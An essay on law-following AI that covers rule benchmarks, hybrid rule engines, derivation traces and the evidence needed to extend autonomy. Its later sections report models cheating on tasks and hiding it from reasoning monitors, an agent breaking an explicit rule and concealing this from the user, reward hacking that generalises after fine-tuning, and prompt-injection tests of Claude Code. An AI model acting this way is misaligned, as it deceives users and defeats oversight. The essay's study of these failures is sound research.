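In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued for "law-following AI", meaning agents that serve their users only within the law and refuse illegal instructions. *Legal Alignment*, which O'Keefe co-wrote, describes two ways to do this. Developers could design a system to act as if the laws that bind people also bound it, or legislators could impose legal duties on AI systems directly.

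One argument for using the law as a target for AI agents is that much of the harm people fear from them, such as hacking and fraud, is already illegal. In democracies, law also comes from institutions that answer to the public, and legislators and courts keep it up to date. Developers would therefore not have to decide alone what counts as acceptable behaviour.

Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to use law in the design of AI. One is to have legal rules specify what a system should do. For example, a coding agent building a website would check each picture's licence before copying it. Someone must then choose which jurisdiction's law applies. For a self-driving car, this is usually the country it is driving in, but for a chatbot it could be the location of the user, the developer or the servers.

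Legal methods can guide how a system interprets unclear instructions. Suppose a model is instructed to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to use public information to identify who runs an anonymous account. The model could compare the request with earlier decisions and consider the purpose of the instruction, as a judge might.

Legal concepts can guide relations between people and machines. The law of agency requires someone acting for another person to stay within their authority, avoid conflicts of interest and sometimes ask for clarification. An AI assistant that manages a user's money could follow the same principles.

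Kolt and his co-authors present legal compliance as a minimum standard, since the law does not address many ethical questions. Compliance can also be too strict, which is why courts sometimes excuse people who break a rule out of necessity, such as a driver who crosses a road line to make way for an ambulance. Concepts such as criminal intent are also hard to apply to a machine. Kolt and his co-authors treat formal notation as compatible with their approach, and list translating laws into code among the ways to build legally compliant systems.

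Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, questions how long this can work. He expects advanced AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and to help write, interpret and enforce the law. Legislators did not write existing law with such agents in mind. If the agents that must obey a traffic code also draft its amendments, their obedience will no longer show that people control them. HSML would have the same problem, because language models could also write the encodings.

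### Exceptions to exceptions

A car given the law in English must also apply it correctly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested how well AI models apply written rules, using 225 invented cases under four sets of rules: two requirements for British citizenship, a construction insurance policy, and a fictional law on spacecraft crews. Each model received the full rules and a list of facts, and had to decide whether the person or claim qualified. The researchers' company, Aethis, makes a rule engine that competes with using a model alone.

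The spacecraft law requires flight readiness, with a chain of exceptions:

- *A*: the applicant has at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- *B*: applicants aged 60 or over are exempt from *A*.
- *C*: the age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- *D*: applicants with at least 1,000 flight hours are always exempt.

As a formula, an applicant passes this requirement if:

> *A* or (*B* and not *C*) or *D*

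A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes because of *D*. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. It got none of the other seven right in ten further attempts at each, so a majority vote would not have helped.

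Most of these failures soon disappeared. In April, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 right with the same prompt and under the same model name. GPT-5.4 had already scored 68, and so did the newer Opus 4.7. On the insurance policy, GPT-5.4 rose from 56 out of 58 in March to 74 out of 74 on an enlarged set. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft cases.

Simpson and his co-authors then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting, with no extended reasoning. Opus 4.7 got 18. The rule engine scored 100% in every test, but its score on the main test is less impressive because the answer key came from the same formal rules the engine was running.

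The researchers tried to fix the earlier failures by telling Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption separately, but its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also wrongly accepted 20 applicants. A similar instruction to take emergency exceptions seriously could make a car cross the line when no exception applies.

### Longer rulebooks

In other tests, the model has to combine many rules or find the right ones first. In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks about US bankruptcy, drawn from a set of 9,765. Exemptions let a debtor keep some property from creditors, such as up to $4,450 of the value of a motor vehicle. The full task is to use where the debtor has lived to work out which state's law applies, then assign the property to exemptions to protect as much value as possible.

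Scores fell sharply when the reasoning became longer or the facts included distracting statements. A program produced the correct answers by searching hand-written encodings of the statutes. To allow this, the researchers left out exemptions that depend on phrases such as "reasonably necessary", so the benchmark covers only law that a formal engine could apply.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compares formal rules with rules in ordinary language. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. Models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, which a solver then ran. On 35 hard tax cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 41% of the time when it answered directly and 22% when it wrote Prolog. On hard baggage cases, it scored 6% when it answered directly and 86% with Prolog.

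The 86% baggage score is weaker evidence for formal rules than it seems, because it came from a prompt with worked examples. Without them, Sonnet 4.5 scored 6% with Prolog as well. Every baggage case uses the same airline policy, so the examples probably showed the model how to encode many of the rules it needed. Direct answers were more often wrong, while Prolog programs more often failed to run, which at least alerts the user.

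OpenAI's o3 held the best score on the hard tax cases, 44%, for two months. In June, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the statute in a file that models could search with ordinary software tools, and let them run code. GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60%, and Qwen3.5-397B, a large model with downloadable weights, rose from 53% to 77%. Smaller models often got worse. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34% to 11%. Slowness explains some of these losses, because with these tools about a quarter of the runs by models with downloadable weights exceeded the ten-minute limit, which is itself far longer than a car behind a solid line has.

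*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the newest test and the one with the newest models, gave 11 models 240 problems in which both the rules and the facts were spread over several files. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 55% overall. Only correct answers earned points, in proportion to the quality of their reasoning, so the share of correct answers may be somewhat higher. The table shows GPT-6.1-Sol's scores when the researchers supplied the relevant rules and when the model had to find them in the original documents.

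| Subject | Average number of rules needed | Rules supplied | Rules not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 12.2 | 86% | 86% |
| Games | 5.6 | 69% | 72% |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 68% | 59% |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 57% | 48% |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 43% | 27% |
| PostgreSQL (a database program) | 13.9 | 25% | 25% |

The models' average score fell from 77% on problems with at most three rules to 24% on those with 14 or more. The number of rules only partly explains this, since tax problems needed more rules than procurement problems but produced much better scores. Models may know tax law better from their training. Choosing the wrong rules after finding the relevant evidence caused 55% of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures. *RuleWeaver* (2026) reports that exceptions also remain a weak point, based on tests with 200 complex rules.

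The doubt expressed in 2022 therefore no longer holds for a short rulebook, since models that can apply a five-level insurance exclusion can probably also apply the three ambulance rules. The doubt is still reasonable for a large body of rules in which the model must find the relevant provisions itself. A whole traffic code is somewhere between the two, and none of these benchmarks covers driving.

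### What each medium does better

Rules written in English cover more of the law than formal rules do. A traffic code in English includes the word "safely" and the duty to make way from the day it is enacted, whereas a formal version contains only what someone has encoded. But a model given the full English text may still fail to apply the provision it needs.

A formal engine is more consistent than a language model, since it always gives the same answer to the same inputs. The model behind a commercial name can change without notice, as Opus 4.6 seems to have done between March and April. A car maker that tested the March version would have had to repeat its tests, even though the change was mostly an improvement. It could avoid this by running its own fixed copy of a model, but rewording a question could still change the answer.

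An engine's answers are also easier to audit, because a reviewer can trace each one to a rule and the rule to a section of the statute. Engineers can still test a policy that exists only as sentences in a prompt by running the same cases before and after changing a sentence, just as they would with code. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) therefore go too far in *Hybrid AI Patterns* when they warn against such policies and say nobody can test them. However, engineers can't prove that a change to the prompt affects no other cases, whereas a solver can often prove this for two formal versions of a policy.

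A rule is easiest to change when it is in the prompt, because only the text needs editing. Changing principles that a model learned in training may require more training. An encoding usually needs both legal and programming work, although the programming takes much less work with language models.

In unforeseen cases, a language model can draw on information that is missing from the rulebook. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane and a police officer waves the car across the solid line. If the formal encoding has no rule about officers' signals, a car that follows it will stay where it is. A language model would probably treat the officer's signal as overriding the road marking. The same flexibility could also lead it to follow signals from someone with no authority to direct traffic.

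### A model for the facts, an engine for the rules

A hybrid system uses a language model to describe the situation and a formal engine to apply the rules. In the car, a model that can interpret camera images and sound would report whether the line is solid, whether an emergency vehicle is approaching and whether there is free space. The engine would then determine what *r1*, *r2* and *r3* require.

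Handschuh and colleagues describe thirteen ways to combine the two, using a rule engine they developed. In a typical one, a rule prompts the model to extract a fact from a document, and the model returns a value with a supporting quotation. Software checks that the quotation appears word for word in the document, and another rule accepts or rejects the value without counting the model's stated confidence as evidence.

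Tests with invented interviews show that the hybrid is worth the extra work when interviews are long. With up to 48 questions, a reasoning model that applied the rules itself made the right decision in at least 58 of 60 runs, about as good as the hybrid. It was right in only 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96, and 45 of its 50 errors at these two lengths were unsafe. The hybrid was right in all 770 of its runs.

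However, on a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right every time and cost less than half as much as the hybrid. A small model extracted 60% of values correctly alone but 45% in a hybrid, because the strict check on quotations rejected some correct values.

Simpson and colleagues tested their hybrid on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks written by others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the facts and the engine applied the rules. The hybrid answered 94.8% of cases correctly, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet alone. Two of the nine tasks, on hearsay evidence and on a clause in loan agreements, accounted for 21 of the hybrid's 29 additional correct answers. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the kind of rule, and many simple clauses may not need an engine.

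The hybrid still got 49 cases wrong. An engine prevents mistakes in combining rules, but it has no way to correct a false input. If a decision depends on ten facts, and a model reads each correctly 99% of the time with independent errors, the chance that all ten are right is:

> 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

A flawless engine could then receive at least one wrong fact in about one case in ten. Some of those errors would not change the result, but a false report of a siren would.

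The encoding can also be wrong or incomplete. In the Korean study of company status, Bae found that rules written by Claude Opus from the complete set of provisions matched 94% of companies' statements in one group of cases from 2015. Rules written from a different selection matched only 35%. An engine would have run both versions exactly as written. Legal terms that need judgement also remain difficult, as they were in the Dutch insolvency system.

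The software between the model and the engine can also introduce errors. In a system built for a hackathon, Handschuh and colleagues found code that changed the model's answers before the engine applied its rules. The code recorded "yes" when it could not reach the model. The engine's explanation would still have looked complete, because it began with the altered answer. A car would make a similar error if it treated a broken microphone as evidence that there is no siren.

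One of the thirteen patterns guards against this by combining several sources, following the strictest verdict and treating a missing answer as a reason for caution. This works for a drone requesting entry to an airspace, where refusal is usually the cautious choice. It is less useful for the car behind the solid line. Staying put may block an ambulance and crossing may cause a collision, so the car's makers would have to decide which mistake is worse.

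### Formal law as a training signal

A formal checker can also help train a language model. Heydari and Leowald propose that the model translate legal texts and arguments into their extended version of Catala, and that a small program check the translation. The checker would reject category mistakes, such as citing a case about remedies to settle a question of jurisdiction, and could test whether the rules ever conflict. The model would be rewarded for translations that pass and would try again after a failure. AI systems have learned to prove mathematical theorems in much the same way.

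The checker would guarantee that the results of calculations, such as deadlines, follow from the formalised rules. For questions of judgement, it would guarantee only that the argument addresses every required factor and that its steps are logically valid, so two lawyers could still disagree about the premises.

Heydari and Leowald suggest that the room for judgement may shrink as courts decide more cases. Suppose a court holds that a park's ban on vehicles covers a moped because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. A later court would have to treat a fast motor scooter the same way. But the precedent would not settle whether the ban covers an ambulance, which raises a consideration the earlier court never weighed.

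The method would remove invalid steps from the arguments that the checker accepts, and it would give the model feedback that doesn't depend on whether an answer sounds convincing. The checker tests the program against formal requirements but cannot compare its meaning with the statute's, so Heydari and Leowald's claim that it also verifies the translation is true only in a limited sense. For example, if a model's first version of the ambulance rules contained a conflict, the model could remove it by ranking the rules correctly or by deleting the duty to make way. Both versions would pass, and deleting the duty is easier. To discourage this, the training would also need to reward agreement with something outside the program, such as court decisions.

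## Explaining decisions and changing behaviour

If the duty to make way had been lost when a car's rules were encoded, the car would stay behind the solid line even with an ambulance behind it, and its passenger would want to know why. A rule engine can explain its decision by saving the steps that led to it as a *derivation trace*. These steps are finding the relevant facts, the rules that apply and the rules that override others.

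### A trace for the ambulance case

In the small rule set for this case, *r1* forbids crossing a solid line, *r2* requires crossing to make way, and *r3* forbids crossing into oncoming traffic. Rule *r2* outranks *r1*, and *r3* outranks *r2*. With a siren behind the car and the other lane clear, the trace is:

> Facts: solid line; emergency vehicle approaching; free space only across the line; no oncoming traffic
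>
> 1. *r2* applies and supports O cross.
> 2. *r1* applies and supports O¬cross.
> 3. *r2* > *r1*, so *r2* defeats *r1*.
> 4. *r3* does not apply, because there is no oncoming traffic.
> 5. Conclusion: O cross.

Software can turn each step into a sentence with a fixed template:

> The car had to cross the line because an emergency vehicle was approaching and the only free space was on the other side. The ban on crossing a solid line also applied, but the duty to make way overrides it. The car would have stayed in its lane if there had been oncoming traffic.

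PROLEG, the Japanese legal language, draws the trace as a diagram of boxes. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, a circle marks each statement the program could establish and a cross marks each one it could not. Solid arrows connect a conclusion to its conditions, and dotted arrows to its exceptions. A lawyer can follow the crosses to find where an argument failed.

A trace doesn't show that a rule is missing. If someone had deleted *r2*, the trace would show that the line was solid, that *r1* applied and that the car must not cross. It would look complete to anyone who didn't know the traffic code. Asking the engine why it did *not* conclude that the car must cross would reveal more, because the answer would be that no rule supports crossing.

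### What an active-inference agent could report

In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023), Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues propose agents that explain themselves by examining their own beliefs. Most of the team worked at VERSES, and they disclose contributing to the Spatial Web working group. They first argue that an auditor can read such an agent's beliefs directly because the parts of its world model carry labels, such as "emergency".

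Their second argument concerns a three-level design. The lowest level chooses actions. The middle level takes the lowest level's beliefs as its data and directs attention, and the top level tracks where that attention is. The agent can then draw conclusions about its own conclusions, and a language model could put them into words.

The simulated car that dislikes horns shows what such a report might contain. Suppose it has heard two sirens and puts the chance of an emergency at 87.5%. With the invented preferences used earlier, the expected free energy *G* of each plan divides into two parts:

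| Source of *G* | Cross | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Horns | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Position on the road | 0.07 | 4.14 |
| Total | 3.07 | 4.20 |

Constant and colleagues use a standard formula to convert these totals into a probability for each plan:

> probability of crossing = e^(−3.07) / (e^(−3.07) + e^(−4.20)) ≈ 0.76

The car could therefore report that an emergency is likely, that crossing will provoke honking, that blocking the lane would be worse, and that it favours crossing by about three to one. This report would be true but would not mention the law, because the ban on crossing affects this car only through the honking. A passenger who wanted to know whether the crossing was lawful would still need the rule engine's trace.

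The simulation also tracks the car's confidence, meaning how clearly one plan looks better than the others according to its model. Constant and colleagues suggest showing this to other road users with a coloured roof light. But in their runs, confidence stayed low when the car lawfully crossed a dashed line with no siren, and rose when it crossed a solid line in an emergency. A car that mistook a siren on the radio for an ambulance could be very confident, and the light would encourage other drivers to rely on its mistake.

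Albarracin and colleagues ran no experiment. Their evidence that such agents can report on themselves is a 2019 model they cite, which reports its own emotional states. The simulated car's model is also tiny, whereas a world model learned from video can have billions of parameters and no labels, so an auditor could not read its beliefs in the same way. A language model used as the interface could also introduce errors by describing the agent's beliefs fluently but wrongly. For a derivation trace, fixed templates avoid this problem but produce duller sentences.

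### What happens before and after the rules

A derivation trace starts from facts that it does not justify. A detector supplies the fact "Emergency vehicle approaching", and the trace is the same whether the sound came from an ambulance, a radio or an ice-cream van. Engineers can attach the evidence to each fact: the sound recording, the detector's probability, the threshold and the software version. A reviewer could then listen to the recording and find out whether there was a siren, but would still not know why the neural network mistook a jingle for one.

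The trace might also not be a *faithful* explanation, which is one that gives the actual cause of the decision. Engineers can test this by replaying the scene in a simulator without the siren. If the car still crosses, the siren was not the reason. They can also keep the siren and switch off *r2*. If the car still crosses, some other part of the software is making the decision, and the trace only gives a legal justification for it.

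### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary English before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, and training can change it without changing the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Google observed this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a penalty for cheating on tasks had also affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of cheating are a fair measure of how much there was, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly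 quadrupled:

> 1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning, and encourages other companies to keep reasoning readable too.

Models can also leave out their reasons without this kind of pressure. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These models are old, and the measure may be too strict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written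 reasoning even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

More worryingly, such text may make misconduct harder to catch. Exame reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken rules. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's account gives neither the number of records nor the cause, and two models from one family may share blind spots. In other tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that actions alone did not reveal. Still, a plausible justification seems able to make a checker dismiss a violation it would otherwise have caught.

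Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model reason outside the usual sequence of steps.

A rule engine's trace does not have this weakness within the rule step, because the steps it records are the ones that produced the conclusion. In a hybrid system, however, a language model may supply the facts, and any explanation it writes of why the white van is an ambulance deserves the same doubt as other written reasoning.

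### Whether explanations help people judge a system

Even a faithful explanation can lead people to trust a system when they shouldn't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI, which combined assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time. Written explanations, shown to some participants, made them more accurate but also made them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. When advice is usually right, people can improve their results by following it more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.

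Some participants could also see the two separate assessments. When these agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made no difference to how much people followed the advice. A remote operator who reads that a car's camera and microphone both indicate an ambulance may be similarly reassured, even if a single roadside advertisement caused both reports.

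Earlier research suggests much the same. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely, and proposes offering explanations mainly when a user's trust is low. However, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong.

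One difference may be whether the reader can check the explanation. Mishra and colleagues point to research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on this than on having an explanation at all. A reader can easily check "Siren detected at 14:02:10" if the recording is attached, but not "the situation required caution". Checking takes time, though, and a passenger has only seconds, so traces are likely to be more useful to an investigator afterwards than to anyone in the car.

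### One edit and its side effects

Once an investigator finds a mistake, someone can change the rule, its priority, a preference or a threshold. The change may take a minute, but finding out what else it affects takes longer.

Suppose passengers complain that the car waits forever behind broken-down vans. British law lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, so an engineer adds this exception:

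> *r4*: stationary vehicle ahead ⇒ P cross
>
> *r4* > *r1*

The new rule does nothing when there is no stationary vehicle. The table shows the four situations in which there is one. "Siren" means that both conditions of *r2* hold.

| Siren | Oncoming traffic | Before the edit | With *r4* | With *r4* and *r3* > *r4* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Must not cross | May cross | May cross |
| Yes | No | Must cross | Must cross | Must cross |
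| No | Yes | Must not cross | No conclusion | Must not cross |
| Yes | Yes | Must not cross | No conclusion | Must not cross |

The first row is the change the engineer wanted, but the last two are dangerous. Rule *r3* still forbids crossing into oncoming traffic, but *r4* now permits crossing and neither rule has priority, so the engine can't conclude whether crossing is allowed. A car that is allowed to do anything not proven forbidden could then pull out in front of a lorry. The engineer didn't edit *r3*, so would probably not think to check it.

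*Regression tests* catch this kind of mistake. They are saved situations with known correct answers, which software reruns after every edit. Here the engineer would expect one answer to change but would find that three had. Adding *r3* > *r4* restores the other two. Someone with legal knowledge must also approve the new expected answer in the first row, or the test suite will keep reporting the intended change as an error.

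These tests can miss errors because they start from the engine's own list of facts. A queue at a red light also consists of stationary vehicles, so the engine receives the same fact for a queue as for a broken-down van. Under *r4*, the car could cross the solid line to overtake the whole queue, and every test in the table would still pass. To find this error, the engineers need tests that start from recorded or simulated scenes.

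Editing a preference can have wider effects than editing a rule, because a preference influences every decision that involves it. Suppose the horn-averse car crosses the solid line too often because of sirens on the radio, and an engineer strengthens its aversion to horns by lowering their preferred probability from 5% to 1%. The penalty for honking rises from ln(1/0.05) = 3.00 to ln(1/0.01) = 4.61. Before the change, the car crossed once an emergency was about 61% likely. With the other numbers unchanged, it is now indifferent when an emergency is certain and stays in its lane at any lower probability. The edit stops the false alarms, but the car also no longer prefers to make way in a real emergency. Rerunning the seven conditions that Constant and colleagues simulated would expose this kind of failure, because they include emergencies in which the car should cross a solid line.

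### Versions and the authority to change them

After an edit, investigators still need the old rules to explain earlier decisions. Each log entry should identify the version of the encoding, the thresholds, the perception software and any learned parameters. An engineer can then replay last month's crossing with last month's software, and return to an earlier version if an edit goes wrong, as programmers already do with ordinary code. The signed, hash-linked log that the Spatial Web Foundation specified for identifiers could also be used for rules, to show who made each change and reveal later tampering.

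A signature shows who changed a rule, but not whether they had the right to. For a car, that right has to be divided among several parties. A legislature decides whether drivers must make way, and a road authority could maintain the official encoding. The manufacturer sets the siren detector's threshold within a regulator's limits, while the passenger chooses the temperature and perhaps the route. A passenger who is late for a flight should not be able to reverse *r2* > *r1*.

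UN Regulation No. 156 already requires manufacturers to track the software versions in the vehicles they sell and to assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. An edit to *r1* would be easy to describe to those authorities.

Checking an edit also takes more than one kind of expertise. In the PROLEG project, lawyers and language specialists reviewed the rules, and then a separate team tested them on cases it had written. The same procedure would suit amendments, but it doesn't work if the system adjusts itself. A car that learned its preferences from local habits could change its behaviour without anyone approving a new version.

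### How affected people can contest a decision

A trace can help people challenge an automated decision more precisely by showing which step to dispute. Suppose the hospital's server refuses the courier's drone. If the trace shows that the operator's certificate has expired, the courier can produce the renewed one, which might settle the complaint in a minute. If it shows that the server applied the hospital's ban to the road outside, the courier can argue that the hospital has no authority there. If the encoding misrepresents the aviation statute, the dispute may have to go to court, which might take a year.

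In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could help. A rule engine can generate such an explanation by changing one fact and running again.

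The people affected by a decision do not always receive the explanation. If the car crosses the line and forces a cyclist off the road, the trace belongs to the manufacturer. The cyclist can contest the decision only if the manufacturer has kept the trace and the law gives her access to it.

### Whether learned components follow an edited rule

Companies usually change a neural network's behaviour by training it further, which alters numbers that the network may also use for many other tasks. Developers cannot list every situation this affects, so they test a sample. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, as a powerful way to influence Gemini's safety. It reports rates, such as how often the model makes the wrong choice in a dilemma or refuses a harmless request.

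The side effects can reach far beyond the training examples. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks, some of which offered a way to cheat. Models trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm then cheated much more on other tasks. A developer can restore the old network, but cannot easily remove one unwanted effect of the training and keep the rest.

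Writing the new rule into a language model's instructions avoids retraining, but the model may disobey. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent built from an official tutorial for converting currencies. When a tool returned something unexpected, the model recognised in its reasoning that an explicit rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and hid this from the user. This is a single case with an older model, and the newest ones seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios. But even at 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat would take at least one of them more than half the time:

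> 1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

An edit to a rule takes effect more reliably if the rule engine controls the action, for example through a shield that blocks forbidden manoeuvres. If a country stops requiring drivers to cross the line for ambulances, the edited shield will keep the car behind the line from the first day. The learned planner may still steer towards the line at every siren, because it was trained to, and the shield will have to stop it each time. The passenger would feel the car swerve and correct itself, so the manufacturer would probably have to retrain the planner as well.

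The engine also depends on learned components for its facts. Suppose a legislature extends the duty to make way so that it covers doctors' cars with green flashing lights. An engineer can add these cars to *r2* in a minute, and the regression tests will pass. But if the detector has learned to recognise only blue lights, it will never report a doctor's car, and the engine will never apply the new rule.

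## Trust and the gradual extension of autonomy

A car whose detector recognises only blue lights will have a perfect record until a doctor comes up behind it with a green one. Someone still has to decide, from records like that, when the car may drive without a person watching. VERSES argued in 2023 that machines that explain themselves and accept corrections will earn people's trust, so people can gradually let go of the wheel. The argument has four steps:

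1. If a system's rules are readable, people can audit it.
2. Audits produce evidence about how the system behaves.
3. Good evidence justifies wider permission.
4. If the system later behaves badly, people can withdraw the permission.

### What an audit can check

Sayegh told an audience in Geneva that HSML labels and self-reporting agents would make AI auditable. Readable rules do help an auditor, who can compare an encoding with the statute and notice that the duty to make way is missing before any car uses it.

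But the encoding shows only how the system is supposed to decide. To check what the system actually does, an auditor needs records that the agent didn't produce. For the courier's drone, she could use the hospital's radar track. She would also need to be the one who chooses which flights to check.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an outside body certify how independently an agent will act. The developer gives that body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent will act with no more than a certain degree of independence. The body then runs tests, which it keeps private so that developers can't tune their agents to them, and issues a certificate if the agent passes. The proposal would allow companies to issue certificates, which adds risk because a certifier that developers choose and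 pay has a reason to be lenient.

The 2023 proposal included its own plan for producing evidence. VERSES, the Spatial Web Foundation and Dentons announced a "global regulatory sandbox" called the Prometheus Project. According to HackerNoon, governments, developers and researchers would use it to test AI systems and standards in simulation before widespread adoption, and to identify which regulations needed to change. There seems to be no public record of the sandbox after the announcement. Someone may have built it without publicity, but regulators have no published results from it to use.

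### What a clean record proves

Suppose a drone has a probability *p* of breaking a rule on any flight, and its flights are independent. The chance of *n* flights without a violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
>
> *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 flights without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. A drone that broke a rule on one flight in a hundred would get through 300 flights without a violation about 5% of the time. If the courier makes 100 flights a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly one violation a day.

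| Clean flights | Upper bound on the violation rate | Time needed at 100 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 month |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 8 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 82 years |

A limit of one in a million might be reasonable for flying too close to a landing helicopter, but no courier can make enough flights to show that it meets that limit. A single violation also raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the courier would then need about 470 flights to show a rate below 1%.

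Repeated trials are often not independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code, a program that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, an automated check decides which commands may run. An outside company tried to hijack the program with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. The company ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4%.

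The result is also weak evidence about the automated check. Without the check, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, a model would resist every one of 720 independent attempts about half the time.

An overall rate can hide a dangerous weakness in rare situations. Suppose an unscheduled helicopter approaches during one drone flight in 1,000. A record of 3,000 clean flights will include about three such encounters. Three successes are compatible with a high failure rate:

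> 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

The courier could therefore have an excellent record with a drone that fails to get out of a helicopter's way more than half the time. Staging helicopter approaches, in simulation or over an empty field, would provide far more evidence about this than another month of deliveries.

A driving examiner can judge a learner from less than an hour of driving, too small a sample on its own, because learners resemble the millions of people who have driven before them. Someone who brakes for a cyclist in a red jacket will also brake for one in a green jacket. A neural network may not, so its good record in one town is weaker evidence of safe driving in the next town than a person's would be.

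Software updates weaken the evidence too. Under Feng and colleagues' proposed scheme, a change to an agent's model, tools or surroundings can invalidate its certificate, though a minor change might qualify for a quicker review. If the courier updates its drones every month, no version will complete more than about 3,000 flights. Readable rules help here because a solver can find which decisions an edit changes, and the old evidence about the rule engine still applies to the other decisions.

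Records from supervised flights are also flawed because, when a dispatcher must approve each flight, they show how the drone and the dispatcher perform together. Suppose the drone made 3,150 flight requests and she refused 150 because they were unsafe. The remaining 3,000 flights may all have gone without incident, but a drone flying alone would have made the other 150 as well. The courier should count her refusals as failures before letting the drone fly without her approval.

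### Obeying the encoding and behaving well

A violation usually means a breach of an encoded rule, because that is what software can count. So a drone might wake the residents of a street at five every morning and still have no recorded violations if nobody encoded a rule about noise.

The count of violations can also penalise good conduct. If the traffic code makes no exception for ambulances, a car commits a violation by carefully crossing a solid line to let one pass, but not by blocking its way.

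A system can also avoid violations by doing very little. A drone that turns back whenever the wind picks up will break few rules, but it will also make few deliveries. A regulator would therefore need the number of abandoned flights, complaints from residents and human reviews of a sample of flights, as well as the number of violations.

### Levels of intelligence and levels of autonomy

Wider permission requires some way of describing how much permission a system has. The 2023 report proposed the AIS International Rating System (AIRS), where AIS stands for autonomous intelligent systems. The IEEE P2874 Working Group included it in its slides on the draft Spatial Web standard, with five levels:

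| Level | Name | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Systematic | Simple reflexes, with no memory or learning |
| L1 | Sentient | Limited memory, and decisions based on an internal model |
| L2 | Sophisticated | Learning, adaptation and long-term planning |
| L3 | Sapient | Reasoning about what other agents think and intend |
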